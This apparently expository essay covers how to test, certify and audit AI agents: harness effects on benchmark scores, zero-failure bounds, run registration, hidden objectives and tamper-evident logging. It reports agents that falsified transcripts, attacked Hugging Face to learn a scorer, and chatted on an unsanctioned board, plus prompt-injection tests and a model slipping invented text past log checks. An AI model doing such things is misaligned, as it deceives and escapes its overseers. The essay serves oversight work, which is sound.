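ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

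| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six scores and come from different effort levels. With effort held at "max", the gap is slightly smaller, 62.7% against 98.6%. The table also shows why a protocol can't leave out one setting just because another matters more. Reasoning effort changes the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other.

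OpenAI had already run into this with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes investigating its poor results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work the game out afresh each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long conversations instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

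OpenAI concludes that people who compare models should use the settings its customers get, though it has an interest in that conclusion because those settings raise its scores. ARC Prize also has a decent reason to use the Standard harness, which gives every provider's model the same interface. For a safety claim, though, OpenAI's argument seems right and even understated. If a tester wants to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous, but the harness makes the model forget its plans, the model may fail because of the harness and seem safer than it is.

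ARC Prize now reports both scores with the harness labelled, but labels get lost. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

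The human baseline needs the same care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. This compares Astra with the typical successful player, since people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. "Human level" could mean the typical successful player or the average tester, so the protocol has to specify which. It also has to record what tools the human testers had. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness where it could write and run its own code, and cautions that its human testers had no such tool.

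### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose Tarnwick wants to add a claim that Desk ignores instructions hidden in incoming emails. Its staff run 300 trials in which an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a payroll file, and Desk never forwards the file. How rare can Tarnwick claim this failure is?

If Desk fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

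p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. So Tarnwick can claim a failure rate "below about 1%" and nothing stronger. At a rate of 1%, a customer who received 5,000 such emails in a year would lose about fifty payroll files.

Stronger claims need many more trials. A bound of 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, a bound of 1% takes 299, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure raises the bound, and Tarnwick then needs more trials to bring it back down.

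### Registering every run before it starts

The formula is valid only if Tarnwick ran one batch and reported it. If Desk fails 1% of the time, it has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99^300). If Tarnwick runs five batches and publishes the best one, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − 0.951^5, or about 22%. With fourteen batches, the chance is slightly above 50%. Restarting the count after every failure can also produce a clean result, since a system with a 1% failure rate takes about 1,940 trials on average to reach 300 successes in a row.

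This can happen without anyone at Tarnwick being dishonest. Staff might have considered the first four batches "pilots", or someone might have looked for a bug in the harness only because the results were bad, and found one. An auditor who receives the fifth log can check every entry and find nothing wrong.

Tarnwick can fix this by registering each run with an outside party before it starts. The entry must include the hashes of the protocol and the system, the planned number of trials, and the time. Tarnwick then has to account for every entry, including runs that crashed or that it abandoned. If there are five entries and Tarnwick publishes one log, the auditor asks for the other four.

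Tarnwick could still rehearse in secret and register only when it expects to pass. This matters less if the registered run uses new, independent trials, because rehearsing doesn't change Desk's failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time still has only a 4.9% chance of passing. Rehearsal matters much more if the registered run reuses the same requests, because Tarnwick already knows how Desk will handle most of them. Somebody else should therefore draw the requests, or at least choose them from a larger pool, after Tarnwick has registered the run.

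### When trials are not independent

The 1,200 answers in Desk's malicious-software test should not be treated as independent trials. Desk complied in roughly 3% of them. If each answer had carried a separate 3% risk, we would expect Desk to comply in at least two of its three answers for about one of the 400 requests. It did so for four. That is a small number, but it suggests, as most people would guess, that some requests are more likely than others to get past Desk's refusals.

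The effect on the bound can be large. Suppose the 300 hidden-instruction trials were 30 emails sent ten times each, and Desk always treats the same email the same way. Tarnwick then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Usually the right bound will lie between the two. NIST's AI 800-3 report recommends statistical models called generalised linear mixed models for situations like this. Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. According to NIST, they can also estimate how hard each test item is and how much of the variation comes from each source. Tarnwick can at least publish how many different emails it used and how many times it sent each one.

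Independence also fails when all the trials share a fault. If the harness doesn't show Desk the hidden text, all 300 trials will come out clean, and running more won't reveal the fault. A good protocol includes a few trials that are supposed to fail, such as runs of an older version of Desk known to obey hidden instructions, to check that the harness detects failures.

Even if the trials are independent, their results apply only to the kind of email Tarnwick sampled. An attacker keeps trying emails until one works and then sends that one to everybody, rather than drawing emails at random from Tarnwick's file.

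### Two designs with a bound built in

The Discovery Certification Protocol combines registration with the zero-failure bound. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, designed it to determine whether an AI agent doing research needed its experiments to reach a result or could have reached it from the information it started with.

First, a sealed test confirms that the agent's result beats a baseline by a useful margin. Fresh copies of the agent then get the same starting information and matching resources, but no experimental measurements. If any copy comes within a small tolerance of the original score, by whatever method, the claim fails. If none does, the protocol puts an upper bound on the chance that another copy would. Ning and colleagues chose 99% confidence and a limit of 5%, which requires 90 attempts without a success. They ran 96, which gives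 a bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.68%.

The tester registers the model, task, budget, exclusions, stopping rule and statistics before the original run. Every attempt that starts stays in the record, including timeouts and crashes. If a procedure makes several attempts and keeps the best one, they count as a single attempt, so nobody can inflate the sample by splitting them up. In one case the researchers amended the rule for timeouts and reported the result under both the old and new rules, which gave the same verdict.

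Ning and colleagues also state how much a pass can miss. If a copy had a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, 96 attempts would reveal this only 62% of the time, and 384 attempts would reveal it 98% of the time. A safety test has the same weakness, and few people who read "no failures in 96 attempts" will work it out for themselves.

The two tests on real data are less impressive than they look. In one, the agent had to fill in a table of 16 values about machine-learning programs that predict the performance of yachts. The original agent had ten measured values and predicted the other six, while the copies had only two and had to guess fourteen, so it isn't surprising that none of the 96 copies matched it. When fresh copies were allowed to take their own measurements, only 9 out of 30 reached the original's score, so the original run was partly lucky. The researchers also ran all the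 tests themselves and issued no formal certificate, which under their protocol requires an independent authority. Still, one of their larger audits took 504 sessions and cost about $61, so money is a poor reason to skip the repeated attempts in a test of that size.

In Levy and Perl's framework, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera, before the developer runs the test. This order is sensible for the same reason that Tarnwick had to choose its 98% before it saw any answers.

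The test uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly disturbed copies of it. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates the chance that a disturbance pushes this score above a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin of error around the average.

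RoMA can estimate the chance of unobserved failures because it assumes a normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the disturbance is a typing error, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates may still be close. In one exhaustive check, the method gave 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. But one close estimate is not a bound, so the method can't give Tarnwick a certificate for Desk's behaviour with mistyped requests.

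Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion per hour, borrowed from aviation. They present it as a proof of concept, with no measurements from a real car, perhaps because so strict a limit is hard to verify. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the failure probability to within one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10^18 images. On small networks, where the probability can be calculated exactly, RoMA came within 1% of the true value, but this limit requires a margin ten million times smaller. The paper also doesn't explain how to convert a chance of failure per image into one per hour. The test samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses even in perfect conditions. A regulator who set the limit publicly but overlooked this exclusion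 could certify a system that doesn't brake safely.

### Official guidance and shared formats

Developers can base their protocols on official guidance, although most of it is recent and in draft. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address tests used for certification and to treat behavioural safety as a separate area, and Tarnwick would benefit from both changes.

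The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, fits Desk even less well. Tarnwick's protocol is for a refusal test of an agent, and the customer's main difficulty is interpreting the result. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or test safeguards, and it specifically leaves out automated refusal tests. It also leaves out agents, though NAAIMES notes that many of the practices apply to them and refers readers to AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR.

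In August NIST also published a draft of AI 200-2, and comments closed on 6 October 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It is broader than AI 800-2 and starts earlier, with what the organisation wants to know. That starting point is useful because a benchmark may not measure what its title suggests. Zhao quotes the draft's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", and adds that even a well-run evaluation can't establish that its result will hold in a new deployment.

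Other projects deal with how to report a test after it has been run. STREAM is a proposed standard for what a developer's model report should disclose about its evaluations, and its first version concentrates on chemical and biological risks. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, logs each run's settings, answers and scores. Every Eval Ever is a shared schema for results from different harnesses. With a common format, a researcher could quickly see that Tarnwick allowed 20,000 tokens per answer and a competitor allowed 200,000, but she could not tell from any format that Tarnwick ran the test five times unless somebody had registered the runs.

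### Hidden objectives

Every method so far measures what a system does while somebody is testing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such measurements can never support some of the claims regulators care about most, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. If one model has no hidden objective, and another has one but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a possible test, their test logs will be identical. A million more clean trials won't distinguish them, because the 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in the test, which is the assumption in doubt.

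Zhao's proof about agents' logs uses the same reasoning. Seth and Sankarapu still accept testing for bounding bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has some capability. The worry is plausible, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that Sol had a hidden objective.

Seth and Sankarapu question whether AI can manage with tests and structured safety arguments, as aviation and medicine do. They say engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. I don't think anyone can yet say the same of a language model that writes its own plans.

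A better reply is to change the claim. A developer can assume the worst about its model and design the deployment so that even a hostile model could do little damage. For Desk, the program that blocks emails to unapproved addresses would be one such control. Tarnwick can test the program by instructing Desk to get past it, and the result doesn't depend on Desk's motives. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such controls are valuable, but point out that laws often concern the model itself. That is a fair point, but it doesn't give Tarnwick a reason to claim more than it can test.

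Seth and Sankarapu would also examine the model's internal activity. They cite research in which simple classifiers trained on such activity caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a pilot that combines these classifiers with two other kinds of internal evidence. An independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence didn't hold up. These are good rules for any protocol. But the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as a claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. It would not settle whether a model has a hidden objective, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the internal methods are still too immature to close the gap alone.

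METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR expects to be more worried in one respect, because the developer may have trained the model either to stop misbehaving or to hide it. METR thinks that ordinary pre-release testing can't show which happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

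## Keeping logs that an outsider can check

Tests show how Desk behaved before customers bought it. Customers depend on its working log to learn what it does afterwards, as does anyone checking Tarnwick's claim that it logs every action Desk takes. Whether an outsider can rely on that log depends on what each entry contains and, even more, on who writes it.

### What to record for each action

Desk needn't write a full entry for every sentence it drafts. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask for a record of the actions that a policy might cover, such as tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and the handing of a task to another agent. An email to somebody outside the customer's company clearly belongs on the list. Desk's entry for one could look like this (invented, like everything about Tarnwick):

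```json
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "correlation_id": "dk-7f31",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z",
  "system": { "desk": "3.2", "filter": "1.8", "email_tool": "2.0" },
  "on_behalf_of": "customer-118/user-6",
  "action": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "accounts@example.org",
    "attachment_hash": "sha256:b40d...77c2"
  },
  "authorisation": {
    "grant": "g-204",
    "issuer": "authorisation server",
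    "policy": "External email, version 2"
  },
  "outcome": "accepted by mail gateway",
  "previous_entry_hash": "sha256:e91a...03fd"
}
```

The arguments are the details that determine what an action does, in this case the recipient and the attachment. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records that an agent queried a database, but not the query or the data returned. An auditor would know that something happened but not whether it was allowed. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. If Desk's log omitted recipients, an auditor couldn't use it to check whether Desk followed a rule against emailing payroll files to outsiders.

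Audit logs can easily omit an action's arguments. AIMS is a draft on identity management for agents from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. According to Zhao, its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but leave out arguments such as an email's recipient.

Desk's entry contains the attachment's hash instead of the attachment. The hash shows that the file Desk sent is the file somebody approved, and using it keeps the payroll out of the log. The grant is a permission issued by a separate server, where the auditor can look it up. The version numbers connect the action to a certificate. If an entry shows filter 1.7, the September certificate doesn't cover that action.

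The times in the log have to be accurate because an approval must come before the action it approves. In one of Zhao's examples, a person approves an email three seconds before the agent logs sending it. If the clocks on the computers recording these two events differed by five seconds, the approval could appear to come after the email was sent.

A correlation identifier is a label that every component attaches to its own record of the same action. If the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all log an email as "dk-7f31", the auditor can match their records immediately. Without the label, she has to match them by recipient, attachment and time, which is difficult when a user sends the same file to the same person twice in a minute.

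The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell a routine message from one the agent reworded to get past the check. If Desk passes part of a task to another agent, that agent's entries need to identify Desk and the user who started the task so that the auditor can trace the actions back to them.

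The outcome is recorded only as "accepted by mail gateway" because the email may still have bounced. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for the decision about an action, the instruction to carry it out, the execution, and the observed effect. Suppose Tarnwick's staff press an emergency stop. A single "stop" entry could mean that somebody decided to stop Desk, that the command went out, that Desk received it, or that Desk actually stopped. AIREP is an experimental proposal from one independent researcher, but anybody designing a log can use these distinctions without adopting the format.

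Keeping such records needn't slow an agent down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Three logs and five states of evidence

Every field in Desk's entry could be false. Worse, Desk could send an email and write no entry. Zhao shows what an auditor can conclude with different evidence, using an invented case in which each of the March emails needed prior approval under policy P-7.

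Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants that people approve, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and independently computes each attachment's hash. Zhao considers five states of evidence, with different emails and different combinations of these records.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. She might reasonably advise the firm to restrict the addresses. But a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so she can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

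In state B, she has all three records for one email. The agent's entry names a grant. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash, so this email met the policy. To support the claim for the whole month, she would have to match every other delivery the same way.

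State C applies to the email to the press address, which contradicts the claim because the server's log is complete and contains no grant for it. The click on "confirm" came from Alvarez's account, and Alvarez may well have meant to send the email. The verdict doesn't rule that out. But the chat window belongs to the agent, so its record of a click is the agent's own report that it was approved. The AIMS draft also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

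In state D, the grant for the email may have disappeared in the storage migration, and Zhao again judges the case undecidable. The agent's log entry also lacks a correlation identifier, and Zhao would have the firm log one for every email sent from then on.

In state E, the signed log passes its checks but lacks the fourth email in the gateway's log. The server has no grant for that email, so the agent broke the policy if it sent the email, but the policy doesn't apply if a person sent it from the shared account. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent the email. The signatures don't identify the sender. They also don't rule out that the firm rewrote the whole chain, because nobody outside the firm holds a copy of an earlier hash.

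### Three conditions for a "supported" verdict

Zhao derives three conditions from the case. The evidence must meet them before an auditor can call a claim about an agent supported. The proofs assume that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never record an action that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. Each proof applies the argument about two histories that leave identical records.

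The coverage condition requires evidence that would reveal any action missing from the agent's log. If every external email must pass through a gateway, the gateway's records can provide this evidence because they include emails the agent didn't log. The auditor should compare the two logs to find deliveries the agent didn't log and logged emails that never reached the gateway.

A mail gateway covers only mail, so if Desk can also upload files to a website, Tarnwick needs a second writer for uploads. Zhao would like official guidance to call for a writer for every class of consequential action.

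The approval condition requires an independent record that a person approved the action with its actual arguments. Suppose the server's log records that Alvarez approved "send email" but omits the recipient. The log would be the same whether the agent sent the email to the firm's lawyer, as Alvarez had approved, or changed the recipient afterwards. Zhao warns that asking people to approve each action may encourage them to trust the system too readily. P-7 lets one grant list several documents for one recipient, so nobody has to approve every email separately, though no record shows how carefully the approver read the list.

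The auditor must check a log's completeness separately from its integrity, because an email that the agent sends but never logs changes neither the signed entries nor any copy of their hashes held outside the firm. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of logs on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, but even a signed log can be missing an email the agent sent.

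These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, because an agent might bypass the gateway. Whether a log counts as independent also depends on whom the auditor doubts. The identity team, the IT team and the agent's team in Zhao's case all work for the same firm, which is fine if she suspects the agent but not if she suspects the firm. A hospital using Desk could send all of Desk's email through its own mail server to keep a record that Tarnwick can't edit.

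### Reading a log and comparing it with another

Zhao's case is constructed, so it can't show how often real logs are wrong or whether a careful reader would notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tests both with a benchmark. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct is not proof of that conduct. Here the party is the harness that runs the agent and writes its log.

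The review first examined sixteen frameworks for building or running agents. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes about itself, and the other thirteen keep no comparable log. A language model made these verdicts and had to quote the relevant lines of source code. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked a sample of the review's other verdicts but none of these, so the finding depends on two models reading code correctly.

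The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found misleading records that nobody had altered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one call in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in more than half of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every entry in those logs is true, but a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing. Of the 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

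Dai and colleagues tested what a reader can detect. They copied 115 records of programming tasks and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. Three language models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies, without seeing the two side by side.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
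| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet is more useful than Gemini for checking records, although it missed half of the altered ones and Gemini caught the most, at 85%. Gemini would also flag far more honest records. If one record in a hundred were false, about 9% of the records Sonnet flagged would be false, compared with about 2% of those Gemini flagged.

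The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions together couldn't pick out the altered ones more often than chance, so readers would probably detect cruder alterations more often. A better model might also improve on these figures, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves the log looking exactly like an honest one.

The model readers identified the fault being fixed in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. When they labelled the passages they had relied on, the share they marked as supported by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on the model's claim that a conclusion is "corroborated".

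Comparing the log with a second one worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder at two points that a harness can't avoid. One part logged the messages between the harness and the model, and the other logged which programs started and which files changed. Software then compared this second log with the harness's own. Events missing from the harness's log were omissions, and events that appeared only there had been invented or altered.

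The cleanest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, including all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls. By the formula for clean trials, the false alarm rate is below about 3.5% if the records are independent. The true bound is probably higher, because the records came from three harnesses doing the same fourteen tasks.

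An earlier test suggests how much work those rules take. A harness legitimately writes some text of its own, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions named in advance, the software flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After the researchers read the records and extended the list, it flagged one. A company that introduces a new log format should expect a similar number of false alarms at first, and must not exempt text just because the flags are inconvenient.

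The recorder needs both of its parts. In one experiment, researchers changed failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's log, so the ledger of messages also recorded passes. The recorder's other part had logged the test program's exit code, which exposed all 11 cases in which there was a failure to hide.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to get invented text past them. It succeeded 35 times by reusing real sentences from the record. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

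Whoever runs the recorder could still rewrite the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger byte for byte. A company that builds its agent on another company's model can therefore use the provider's copies as a further check, but a developer that runs its own model has no outside provider to supply them.

The researchers ran the benchmark themselves, on five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. An office agent that works for days with email, calendars and other agents would produce messier records. The recorder also doesn't check the prompts a harness writes, and for the last tool result of a run, which never goes back to the model, it has only the program's exit code.

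### Agents that falsified their own records

The false records in that benchmark came from researchers, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

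OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

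The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of tool calls. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small, and Greenblatt (2026) calls them tests that were easy to notice. The agents also changed some activity logs they could reach, but the investigators saw no agent successfully edit the source of the transcripts. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

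Wijk and colleagues covered about a week of activity and warn that their data missed a small fraction of it. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The 7% is therefore better evidence that this happens than of the rate other developers should expect.

It does weaken one of Zhao's assumptions, that an agent may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. The proofs about what an auditor can't support still hold, because an agent that can also invent entries only makes her job harder. But she can no longer treat the agent's entry as proof that an action happened, and needs the gateway, or a recorder like the one in the benchmark, to confirm it.

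That second record has to be out of the agent's reach. Dai and colleagues ran each of their 84 agents on an isolated network whose only way out was through the recorder, and gave the harness no access to the ledger. Tarnwick should protect its test logs as carefully as its working logs. An agent that believes its score depends on a transcript has a reason to alter that transcript, even if it has no reason to mislead Tarnwick's customers.

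### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A second writer shows whether the log was complete when Desk wrote it, but Tarnwick could still edit the log a year later, when a customer complains. A hash chain exposes such an edit if an outsider holds a later hash. Checking one entry then means working through every entry between it and that hash, so a Merkle tree is much quicker for a log of a million entries.

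A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Here is the tree for a log with eight entries:

```
                 root
            /            \
          A                B
        /   \            /   \
      a1     a2        b1     b2
     /  \   /  \      /  \   /  \
    1    2 3    4    5    6 7    8
```

The numbers at the bottom stand for the hashes of the entries. The value a1 is the hash of 1 and 2 together, A is the hash of a1 and a2, and the root is the hash of A and B. Changing any entry therefore changes the root.

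Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. Tarnwick sends her the entry and three hashes (4, a1 and B). She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with 4 to get a2. She combines that with a1 to get A, and then with B to get the root. If her result matches the root she already had, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes (20 doublings give 1,048,576 entries). A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes take up about 640 bytes in total. The auditor can also check one entry without seeing anybody else's emails.

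A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as the shorter one. For example, the auditor may have saved the root, A, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, Tarnwick sends her B. She combines it with her saved A and compares the result with the new root. If Tarnwick has edited entry 2 since she saved A, the new tree contains a different A, and Tarnwick can't feasibly find a B that produces the new root when combined with her saved A.

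Tarnwick therefore only has to publish an occasional checkpoint, a signed statement of the root, the number of entries and the time. If it published only one a day, it could rewrite almost a day's entries before anybody had a hash to compare them with.

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. (These are unrelated to safety certificates like Tarnwick's.) A criminal might trick a company that issues them into providing a valid certificate for a bank's website, and the bank might well never find out. With Certificate Transparency, issuers submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any in its name that it didn't request.

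*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes applying the idea to the decisions of AI systems. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF and expired on 12 July 2026, so it has no standing as a standard. Kamimura points out that many logs can show that nobody changed an entry but not that nobody left one out. To fix this, he proposes inclusion and consistency proofs, along with numbered entries.

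The proofs reveal whether someone has removed an entry from the log, and a missing number reveals a gap. Neither reveals an email that Desk sent without creating an entry or using a number.

Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because major browsers reject a certificate that doesn't come with signed promises from log operators to include it. An issuer can still create an unlogged certificate, but it won't be much use to a criminal. Tarnwick could copy this by having the mail gateway refuse any email from Desk that arrives without a receipt from the log. The disadvantage is that Desk couldn't send email through the gateway while the log was down. Zhao suggests a similar check for approvals, with the gateway checking the grant before it delivers an email.

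The IETF has a working group on a more general version called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). As Kamimura describes it, somebody signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a receipt that proves it is there. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check them without the signer's help. The group focuses mainly on software supply chains, but according to its charter the approach also suits other supply-chain statements.

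Besides its working log, Tarnwick could use such a service to register certificates, their revocations and the protocol for each test. Registering the protocol before the test would give the auditor her list of planned runs. The service would prove that Tarnwick made each statement and didn't withdraw it unnoticed, but it wouldn't check whether the statement was true, for example whether Desk refused 396 requests.

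### Showing everyone the same log

Tarnwick could still keep two logs, giving the auditor a checkpoint for the real one and a customer a checkpoint for a version without the embarrassing emails. Inclusion and consistency proofs would verify for both logs, and neither the auditor nor the customer would notice unless they compared checkpoints.

A witness is an outside party that compares a log's checkpoints so that others don't have to. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed, and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that new entries were added without changing the earlier ones. The witness needs only hashes for this, so it never sees logged data such as a customer's email.

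The number of witness signatures that readers require affects whether Tarnwick can get them to accept two conflicting checkpoints. If readers require two of three witnesses to sign, two conflicting checkpoints would need four signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If one signature were enough, Tarnwick could show each version to a different witness, and all three could be honest without noticing the conflict.

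Witnesses also make it possible to detect deletions from the end of a log. If Tarnwick deletes the last fifty entries of a hash chain, the shorter chain still passes every check. Abak reserves the highest of three assurance levels for records where an independent witness has signed both the latest hash and the length of the chain, so that a reader can see if entries have disappeared. It also points out that two different signing keys don't prove that two independent parties are involved, because one company can hold both. The highest level shows only that nobody has removed entries from the end of the log since the witness signed, not that the log was complete or its contents true.

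As a simpler precaution against a dishonest log operator, Kamimura suggests regularly publishing the log's roots somewhere the operator can't control, such as a trusted timestamping service. This makes old entries hard to rewrite, but it exposes a second version of the log only if readers all know where to look and check there.

### Standards still in draft

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and two standards in preparation should give developers more detail about how to do it. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, along with an information model. Developers are meant to use it with a risk management system.

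National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by early June. Zhao found it still at that stage in September.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is a little further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft released for comment in May, covers choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and recording events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system. It relies on the international standard for some of its requirements. According to Zhao, its official status on 29 September was "Under Approval".

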